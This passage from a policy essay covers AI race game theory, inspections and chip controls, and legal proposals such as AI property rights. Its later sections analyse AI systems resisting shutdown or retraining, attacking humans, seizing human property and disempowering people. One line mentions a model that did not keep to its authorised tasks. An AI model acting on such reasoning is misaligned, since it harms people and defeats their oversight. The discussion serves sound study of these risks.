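Outsiders don't have to join immediately if the signatories are far enough ahead. Suppose the nearest outsider is 12 months behind and keeps moving at today's full speed. It will catch up in 12 months if the signatories stop completely, 24 months if they continue at half speed, and 48 months if they continue at three-quarters speed. Slower progress at the frontier may also leave the outsider with less to copy, which would make the lead last a little longer.

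IFP wants to lengthen this period by tightening controls on chip exports and by helping American companies stop rivals from training on American models' answers. Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead. These measures would give more time to reach a pacing agreement, but they might make it harder to get the outsiders to join later. The state newspaper China Daily has already compared Amodei's proposal to a club that wrote its rules before announcing its guest list.

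## What changes when governments race?

A company that breaks a contract can end up in court, but no court can make governments keep their promises. A state that breaks a treaty may lose trade, aid or allies, but only if other states choose to impose those losses. An agreement between states therefore lasts only while each side would rather keep it than face the other's response.

Governments also have more than profit at stake, since they may fear that losing a race means losing a war or their independence. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if their country paused, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Such fears amount to high enmity in the race models, because losing to the rival seems almost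 as bad as a disaster.

Secrecy is also harder to overcome. A data centre may do both military and commercial work, so an inspector could learn things that would be useful in a war.

A government in a technology race relies on the same developers it might restrain. The American AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to innovation. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump and Vance pressed the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive. The same administration also decides which chips Nvidia can export to China.

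### How far behind is dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that learn about a risky technology in three steps. At any time, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. A state that reaches the third step can win safely. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, its enmity, which is always less than 1.

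Suppose one state is at the second step and its rival is at the first. Each time the laggard deploys its best technology, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The leader can deploy something just as powerful that it understands better, with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. (It could also use its own most powerful version, with a 14% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster.) Each state has a 1% chance of moving up a step in each period. These figures are close to some that Stafford and colleagues use, and their model then gives these overall chances of disaster:

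| Enmity | One state is ahead | Both are at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

The laggard causes the jump to 41%. If it waits, the leader will probably win. When one of the leader's attempts ends the race, the leader wins in 13 cases out of 14 and both states suffer a disaster in the other. At *e* = 0.9, this gives the laggard an average loss of 0.91. When one of the laggard's own attempts ends the race, the result is a disaster in 11 cases out of 14, but its average loss is only 0.79, so it takes the risk. At *e* = 0.5, its average loss when the leader's attempts end the race is only 0.54, so it waits.

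A laggard is dangerous when it is behind but still capable of winning. If it catches up, it can have the same chance of ending the race with far less danger, so it becomes careful. A laggard whose technology has almost no chance of winning stays out of the race.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, races between evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous, because a tiny cut in safety is enough to win. In the example here, a state would have to raise the risk of disaster from 1% to 11% to beat an evenly matched rival, and winning isn't worth that risk. Which model fits depends on whether states can gain an advantage through many small compromises on safety or only through a few large ones.

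Stafford and colleagues point out that other countries could make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead, but they are wary of recommending either. Reducing enmity is a safer policy because in their model it never makes a disaster more likely.

### When a safer technology makes disaster more likely

Safety research can backfire in this model. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and researchers can make the most powerful version safer. With one state a step ahead, the overall chance of disaster in the least dangerous equilibrium is:

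| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |

When enmity is low, a 25% risk makes both states wait, and they use only the weaker version even if the laggard catches up. If the risk is 15%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. When enmity is high, they already deploy that version at 25%, so making the technology safer reduces the danger without changing their decision.

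Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from fielding partly because they fear accidents. A modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to use them while the danger is still large. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such results until they have reduced the risk substantially, or work to make a less powerful version safer so that governments choose it instead.

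This is a good reason to be careful about improving a particular weapon, but a weak reason to hold back safety research in general. It applies mainly to rivals cautious enough to leave a technology unused, and only if they know how dangerous the technology is.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons with it. In *The IAEA Solution*, another draft from the Centre, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar bargain could stop an AI race.

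In their model, ordinary AI discoveries make money, and one of them will eventually lead to a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

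When only the leading state does research and it shares the results, the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader knows it will reach the breakthrough first. Both states also suffer fewer accidents, because only one is experimenting. But the leader has to share its profits. In one example, a discovery worth 0.9 a year to the leader alone is worth 0.45 a year to each state when shared.

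Whether both sides accept can depend on the size of the gap. In that example, they agree only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. The bargain also requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 a year to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it has less to fear from a race.

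If the profits from ordinary discoveries are low, a state that is far behind drops out without any bargain. If they are very high, both states race however large the gap between them. The bargain is most useful in between, when discoveries come quickly but any one of them is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

Paying the laggard to stay out would be simpler, but it can fail where sharing technology works. Suppose the leader promises $10 billion a year to a laggard two years behind. The laggard stops its research, so it falls further behind each year. Once it is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before then, so the leader never makes the offer. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise.

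The bargain can sometimes survive without inspections. If the breakthrough is probably many steps away, or accidents would be very harmful, secret research isn't worthwhile for a laggard that already gets the leader's older discoveries. If the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can share discoveries on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may collapse by bad luck, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader has found nothing new or is hiding its results.

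Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The final 1968 text promised those countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

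Researchers disagree about how much the bargain limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Security guarantees from allies also persuaded countries not to build them. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made this less likely.

AI would be a harder case. A power station can help someone make a bomb only if they also have a particular kind of fuel plant, which inspectors can watch. Older AI research may lead much more directly to newer AI. Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could reduce this problem by letting its rival use finished AI systems online without revealing how they work. But the rival would then depend on a service the leader could switch off.

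### Are the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two writers who think it would be too dangerous for either country to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily and gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but a country that builds a superintelligent AI may win at once, leaving its rival no chance to retaliate.

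The forum post's formulas allow a test of these claims. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing costs 10, a disaster costs each side 40, and each country is equally likely to win if both build. These are one country's expected payoffs at two levels of risk:

| | 10% chance of disaster | 30% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | 5 | −5 |
| Only the rival builds | −13 | −19 |
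| Both build | −4 | −12 |

At 10%, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, each would rather refrain if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the game changes from one to the other at 20%.

Ash's fear of losing doesn't affect that boundary, but it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before refraining. At a 30% risk, refraining is better only if the country is at least 58% sure that its rival will refrain too. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, the country would have to be at least 81% sure. So Aschenbrenner and Ash could be wrong about the type of game and still be right that an agreement would be fragile without very good inspections.

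Both governments also have to believe that the danger is high. If one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 30%, the first will build whatever the other does. The second can foresee this, so it will build too.

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether because they see no finish line. They argue that an AI lead is temporary because knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model four months later. Competitors can also train their own models on a model's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to three Chinese developers. On this view, a country could turn an AI lead into permanent dominance only by using the lead to conquer or disable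 its rival.

If they are right, winning is worth much less. Suppose it is worth 2 instead of 10, and losing costs 2. At a 10% risk of disaster, building alone is worth −2.2, so the game is a stag hunt even at the lower risk. The risk above which the game becomes a stag hunt falls from 20% to about 5%.

The weak point in Arbel and Tokson's case is AI that can improve itself. If such AI sharply accelerated progress, a lead of a few months could become very large before anything leaked. They reply that each improvement will probably be harder than the last, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. They admit that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, have given countries leads lasting decades. Those leads rest on factories and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than software.

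Nobody can settle this from the evidence so far, because the four-month gap after o1 comes from a period when people still did most AI research. But whoever is right, governments can see that belief in a race makes one more likely, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

### What inspectors can count

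Inspectors can count the physical things needed to train the most capable models. Training takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. Even a hidden data centre would need chips, power lines and cooling.

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count hardware. Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses more than 100,000 chips for 100 days. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, then after three years a country could train an equally capable model with 12,500 chips in the same time. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

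Counting the chips in each country doesn't show who is using them either. Lau and colleagues describe how Chinese developers could train models on restricted chips by renting time on them in other countries' data centres.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes monitoring chips to verify limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against the developer's records, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply. However, both countries would have to trust the chips, many of which come from an American company.

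Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, goes further and proposes that developers register each large training run in advance. They could then use cryptographic proofs to show, without revealing the model's design, that they had kept to the plan. Automatic penalties would follow within 72 hours of a confirmed breach. Members would also have to share their models with one another, which seems unlikely between military rivals. Young describes conditions under which cooperation would last, but the argument relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every breach, even though Young's game-theoretic model assumes that audits miss a fifth of them.

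Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of visiting a secret project each year and an 80% chance of recognising it if they do. They would have a 40% chance of finding it within one year and a 78% chance within three. Inspections therefore work well against projects that take years, but much less well if AI progress becomes so fast that a country could break out in a few months.

The penalty for cheating has to make up for the breaches that inspectors miss. If cheating is worth 50 to a state and has a 40% chance of being discovered, the state must expect to lose more than 125 if caught. With no court to impose that penalty, other states would have to.

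### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose one such penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it finished. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually bomb data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading powers are already in it.

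This partly answers Ash. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, which would be too late against a country that had already won with AI, but sabotage comes earlier. In the table above, a country that builds alone at a 10% risk of disaster expects to gain 5. If successful sabotage would leave it with a loss of 10 instead, the threat deters it when sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, even though neither country trusts the other.

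The threat works only if a state can tell when its rival is getting close, which is difficult when the decisive step may be a new algorithm. A state that waits too long loses, so it has a reason to attack early, perhaps on mistaken evidence. In the same table, a state loses 13 if only its rival builds. If an attack were certain to stop the rival, the state would accept a 10% risk of a war in which it lost 100, because the expected loss would be only 10. Arbel and Tokson warn that a threatened country might even consider a nuclear strike.

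Hendrycks and colleagues recommend setting clear rules about escalation and building data centres far from cities, to limit the damage from an attack. Inspections would also help, because a state that can see its rival isn't seeking dominance has no reason to attack. Deterrence may therefore be more useful as a reason to accept inspections than as a substitute for them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

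In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a hospital's computers in the other, the victim might think it was an attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Reports may also reveal secrets,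 so the channel will last only if both sides protect what they learn.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese state media reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

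Trump also announced that the two countries would develop "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would start. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal between two powers instead of a worldwide one.

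None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The principle about military decisions is the closest to a rule, but neither country has said how the other could check that it is being followed. This would be hard because a weapon with a human supervisor can look exactly like one without.

### Do chip controls buy time?

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though its policy has changed repeatedly. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

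The rules became stricter in November. On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. A week later, the department put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to tighten the rules further. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving it remote access to them. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips.

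Supporters of export controls on chips argue that a longer lead gives the United States time to be careful. If China is six months behind, an American developer that spends nine months on safety work loses its lead. If controls extend the gap to 18 months, the developer can do the same work and still be nine months ahead. Controls also make chips easier to track, which any later agreement would require.

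But the extra time improves safety only if someone uses it for safety. American developers also race each other, and a wider lead over China would not stop that. A rule that applied to all of them would let each use the extra time for safety without falling behind the others.

Controls may also narrow the gap in other ways. Trump acknowledged that China would make its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. Arbel and Tokson add that Chinese developers have had to find more efficient methods because they have fewer chips. Those methods could help them compete using whatever chips they get, and would make limits on computing harder to enforce.

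Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that controls would make the race safer if they left China too far behind to win, but could make it much more dangerous if they kept China slightly behind while increasing its hostility. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. That sounds like the laggard in the model that could still win, although the model doesn't measure how large the real gap is or how much controls increase hostility.

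Controls could also become part of a bargain. Selling a rival older technology while keeping the newest resembles Stafford and Trager's proposal, but in their version the rival gives up its own most dangerous research in return. The reported chip approvals included no such condition. If the United States permanently banned sales by law, it would have less to offer China in exchange for restraint and inspections.

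## Does institutional design matter whichever agents are most capable?

Export controls, company charters and safety audits apply to particular countries or companies, which may not end up leading. Some writers therefore prefer to work on general rules, such as property and contract law, that would still matter if an unexpected company, state or AI system became the most capable. In this argument, an agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a government or an AI system.

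### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows which agent will become most capable.
2. Changing what an agent values requires access to it, for example to an AI system's training or a company's leaders.
3. Rules that change payoffs affect any agent that responds to incentives and can't exempt itself.
4. Good rules are therefore useful across many possible futures.

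The less anyone knows about which developer will lead, the stronger the case for general rules. Suppose five developers are equally likely to lead, and a research team with access to one of them has a 90% chance of making its AI safe. The team then has an 18% chance of making the leading AI safe. A law that reaches four of the five developers and works half as well has a 36% chance. But if the team's developer had a 60% chance of leading, the team's chance would be 54%, more than the 45% the law would have if it reached all five.

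The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a team can publish a method for training safer AI and any developer can then use it. But if the method takes time or money, developers still need a reason to use it, and rules can provide one. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, since a very powerful agent might be able to exempt itself from the rules.

### Choosing neighbours by their laws

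The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots, which for him included any AI, must have the right values. He thought they had overlooked the larger issue.

Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to emigrate. They would want a country where they had friends, work that pays, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, and few would choose one by how its people answer surveys about values. He argues that while robots are about as capable as people, people should likewise want robots that are productive and obey the law. Once robots are far more capable, people will be more like retirees abroad, with few skills to sell but savings to live on. They will be safe if the robots use the same law to keep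 the peace with humans as they use among themselves.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today could protect people's descendants if interest rates stay high and property rights stay secure. At 5% a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $115,000 in 50 years. This doesn't help people who can't save, and critics of the argument doubt that property rights will stay secure.

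The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems would always have benign values and would build only successors that shared them. Hanson replies in *Chalmers Reply #2* that it would be easier and safer to pay later generations, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties.

One reader of Hanson's 2009 post asked why people who could build robots to obey the law wouldn't give them other good values too. They probably should if they can, but outsiders can check whether an agent obeys a law more easily than they can check what it values. For example, a diner can look up whether a restaurant passed its hygiene inspection, but not whether the owner cares about customers.

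Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022) similarly argue, in the *Welcome New Players* chapter of *Gaming the future*, that people needn't worry about what AI systems want as long as those systems can get it only through voluntary cooperation. They take the American constitution as a model because its framers made institutions check one another instead of relying on good rulers. They also warn against any attempt to build a single dominant AI, even one with good values, because it could provoke a nuclear-armed rival to attack first.

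This plan requires very good defences, since an AI that can steal what it wants doesn't need to trade for it. The chapter begins by assuming that computer security is already good enough, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that it isn't.

### Why humans and AI systems might fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) turn the general argument into a legal proposal. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and are powerful enough to do serious harm. Under current law, such a system would belong to the company that built it. If the system shared 40% of the company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The system could achieve little of what it wanted after being switched off or retrained, so it would have a reason to resist. Its owner and the government would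 then try harder to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game that the two sides play once. The following example uses invented numbers. Humans and AI systems each control 50 units of resources. A surprise attack has a 70% chance of success and destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80. The attacker therefore expects 56 and its victim 24. If both attack, the war destroys 40 units, and each side has an even chance of winning the other 60. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff:

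| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 50, 50 | 24, 56 |
| **Humans attack** | 56, 24 | 30, 30 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides end up with 30 when they could have had 50.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not help much, because the systems already expect people to switch them off. Giving them a right not to be switched off has two weaknesses. People can't credibly promise to respect that right as the systems grow more powerful, and any gain it gives one side is a loss to the other. In the example, each side can expect 56 units from a surprise attack, so it needs at least that much to prefer peace. Peace would therefore have to provide at least 112 units in total, but there are only 100 to divide.

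A division could work if the odds were different. If a surprise attack by the AI systems succeeded 75% of the time and one by humans 45%, the AI systems would need 60 and humans 36, so a split of 62 to 38 would satisfy both. Nobody knows the real odds, so Salib and Goldstein don't want to rely on finding such a split.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose to give these AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who wrongfully harm them.

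Ordinary sales can be prisoner's dilemmas too, as Salib explains in the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. A buyer who takes the goods without paying might gain 5. If the seller can sue, that gain falls to 2, which is less than the buyer gets from an honest purchase. Buyers therefore pay, and the parties rarely have to go to court.

Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. But they could make many small bargains. For example, people might give an AI system time on their chips in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. If either side broke that contract, the courts would still be there to enforce it. Each trade also leaves both sides better off, so the total to be divided grows.

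Suppose trade adds 1 unit a year to each side's resources for as long as the peace lasts. If both sides discount the future at 5% a year, this is worth 20 today, so lasting peace is worth 70 to each. An attack ends the trade. The value of a surprise attack by the AI systems depends on its chance of success:

| Chance of success | Expected value of attacking | Value of continued trade |
|---|---|---|
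| 70% | 56 | 70 |
| 80% | 64 | 70 |
| 87.5% | 70 | 70 |
| 95% | 76 | 70 |

Trade is better than attack until an attack's chance of success reaches 87.5%. If trade were worth 2 units a year, peace would be worth 90 units, and even certain victory would be worth only 80. But AI systems capable enough to be almost sure of winning a war probably also have less to gain from trading with people, so attack becomes more attractive as they become more capable.

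Peace also requires some trust. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, getting 30 instead of 24, so trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At a 70% chance of success, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 30% likely to do so. That is a modest requirement, but people who can see the AI systems' chance of success approaching 87.5% would have a reason to attack while they still could.

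The other two rights make contracts valuable to AI systems. If a company could legally take everything its AI system earned, the system would gain nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights such as the vote. They also argue that the three rights would make it possible to impose legal duties on AI systems, because a system with property has something to lose. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Salib, suggested that reputation might support trade without any legal rights. Salib agreed that reputation helps, but said it works best in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly.

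Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell even if AI systems became better at every task. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and checking its laboratory records would take it an hour. A person needs ten hours to check them and charges $200. The system saves $800 by hiring the person, which is an example of what economists call comparative advantage.

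This argument is weaker if developers can copy AI systems, as they can. If a second copy could check the records for $5 of computing, a person could charge at most $5 for the same ten hours. People would still have a comparative advantage, but the wage would be too low to live on, and trade with them would add little to the value of peace. Trade would add more while chips were scarce, because running another copy would then take computing away from more valuable work.

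Letting AI systems keep their own earnings would also change the race between developers. A developer would receive only what its system agreed to pay, so winning the race would earn it less. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive expects this to make companies work harder on alignment (getting AI systems to act on people's goals), because only an aligned system would choose to repay its training costs. The lost income would also give companies a reason to lobby against such a law.

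### Could AI systems respect only each other's property?

Guive thinks AI systems would avoid taking people's property because doing so would make their own less secure, an argument that doesn't depend on human labour. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take all of Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards.

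*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a forum post, explains how law could work among agents that don't care about each other. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then secretly recruit a majority, and each person approached has a reason to report the plot. Those who join also know that they might be the next minority.

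Suppose ten equally powerful AI systems own 90% of everything and humans own the rest. If the systems seize the humans' property and share it equally, each one's holding rises from 9% to 10%. The seizure is not worthwhile if it leaves each system with more than a 10% chance of losing everything in a later seizure. If humans own half of everything, each system's holding doubles from 5% to 10%, so the seizure is worthwhile unless that chance is above 50%. On this reasoning, humans are safer if they own a small share of a very rich world than if they try to keep most of it.

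Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, doubt that AI systems would see a risk to themselves in taking people's property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief. People never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures. AI systems could similarly keep their promises to one another while taking whatever they liked from people. Each system's chance of being the next victim would be close to zero, so even a small gain would be worth taking.

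Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems may not need human law to cooperate. The systems might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. People couldn't take part because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trick. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of most of the world to a human city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They can't say when the humans would take over, but they are confident that the arrangement wouldn't last.

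Guive replies that AI systems will probably find it harder to trust each other than this suggests. Neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI, are opaque even to themselves, and if two parties built an AI together, one could hide a flaw in it. He adds that people can talk to AI systems, whereas they can't bargain with animals. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his stock because both belong to the same legal system.

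The historical evidence for this reply is mixed. Guive notes that the British didn't confiscate all property in India. But the British wanted taxes and goods from Indians, and AI systems might not want these from people. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Guive thinks this hurt Americans too, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers. If so, the case shows that a powerful group may rob a weaker one even when the powerful group would be better off holding back.

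Both sides think a clear line between humans and AI systems would be dangerous. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against separate laws for the two groups, because if one group's property were seized, the other wouldn't fear for its own. Guive expects people to be safest if many kinds of AI system develop gradually and work alongside humans in organisations. This seems the best available answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it depends on how AI develops, which property law can't control.

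### What if institutions stop needing people?

AI systems could leave people powerless without breaking any laws. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems fill these roles, governments and companies lose a reason to look after people, even if the law stays the same.

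Suppose a government gets $900 of every $1,000 in revenue from people's work and spending. If people stop cooperating, it loses 90% of its income, so it has to listen to them. If AI companies instead provide $950 of every $1,000, the government loses at most 5% when people stop cooperating.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's comparison with retirement. Pensioners keep their property and votes without working, but they live among younger people who expect to grow old themselves and so have a reason to keep the system fair. AI systems won't have that reason, because they won't expect to become human.

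AI property rights could make the problem worse by letting AI systems grow rich. Like companies, they could then influence laws without having a vote. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that AI systems would use contracts to gain power, but argue that the rights would still do more good than harm. They also suggest legal penalties for AI systems that try to gain too much power, though the government would still have to be willing to impose them.

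People could keep some leverage by holding shares in AI companies or by requiring human approval for important public decisions. Such measures would be easier to introduce while governments still depend on people than later.

### Can institutions keep up?

Institutions often change slowly. The property and price systems that Duettmann and colleagues admire took thousands of years to evolve, according to their book's *Overview*. Illinois left 18 months between passing its audit law and the first audits, as long as the whole takeoff takes in Gan's model when developers race.

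Contract and property law already exist, so legislators would only need to extend them to AI systems. That could be much faster than creating a new institution. However, courts would have to decide what counts as one AI system when a developer can run thousands of copies.

Guive accepts that his argument works only if AI advances fairly gradually. In the model he uses, once AI systems can improve their own software, progress speeds up explosively if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Guive thinks the historical data, which are very noisy, make it about 50% likely that AI research has met this condition. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data. In a very fast takeoff, there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AI systems would have to produce their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at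 5% to 10%.

This is his personal estimate. He last edited the essay in January 2026, and AI companies have automated more of their research since then. A reader who thought a very fast takeoff was 50% likely could accept the rest of his argument and still think property rights are a poor main defence.

### Is alignment itself partly institutional?

In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that people's views of acceptable behaviour depend heavily on shared institutions, which for her range from courts to an argument about who left the milk out. Those institutions have to be stable enough for people to plan around and flexible enough to deal with new situations. She thinks the case for rules over values misunderstands where human values come from, because it treats rules and values as alternatives.

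Hadfield therefore criticises developers who collect people's preferences and train AI systems to match them. She also criticises constitutional AI, which trains a system on a written list of principles. A real constitution uses broad phrases such as "due process", and courts with detailed procedures decide what they mean. She thinks the document makes little sense without the courts. Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) also argues for a "law-first" approach to alignment.

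Hadfield wants AI systems to be able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar community, as a human newcomer can. Her group is testing whether an AI agent does this better if it pays special attention to what the community punishes. Some of the tests include arbitrary rules that the agent couldn't guess from general principles.

This skill would help general rules work for many different AI systems, including ones built by developers that legislators had never heard of. But an agent can understand a rule without wanting to follow it, as a good con artist understands what people will punish. Hadfield's approach still needs either enforcement or training that makes AI systems care about the rules.

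In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper points out that nuclear technology reliably does what its operators want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying a city. Nuclear war remains possible because of institutions rather than engineering. Alignment would be enough to make AI safe only if the people in control were responsible and the combined effects of many systems caused no disaster. If powerful AI spreads widely, Casper thinks some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He would prioritize government expertise, accountability and preparation for disasters.

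A commenter on Casper's post objected that safety needs both kinds of work. The strictest containment technology is still useful, the commenter argued, even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without it. Casper agreed that technical solutions are worth having, but thought alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough. The incidents of 2026 make that hard to accept, since OpenAI shelved a model that hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks. But Casper's point about irresponsible users doesn't depend on alignment methods already being good enough.

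Another commenter doubted that the struggle would be never-ending, arguing that systems much smarter than people could solve most of today's coordination problems. On this view, the next few decades are what matter, because that is when people will hand over control. Even if that is right, institutions will affect who hands over control and on what terms.

### An agent beyond enforcement

Rules lose their force before any agent becomes stronger than all the others combined. If one agent has 20% of the world's economic and military power, the others could defeat it even if half of them stayed out of the fight. If it has 45%, the others have 55%, and only a fifth of them need to stay out for it to be stronger than the rest. Duettmann and colleagues similarly warn that voluntary cooperation could break down if the rest of the world is not much bigger than one agent.

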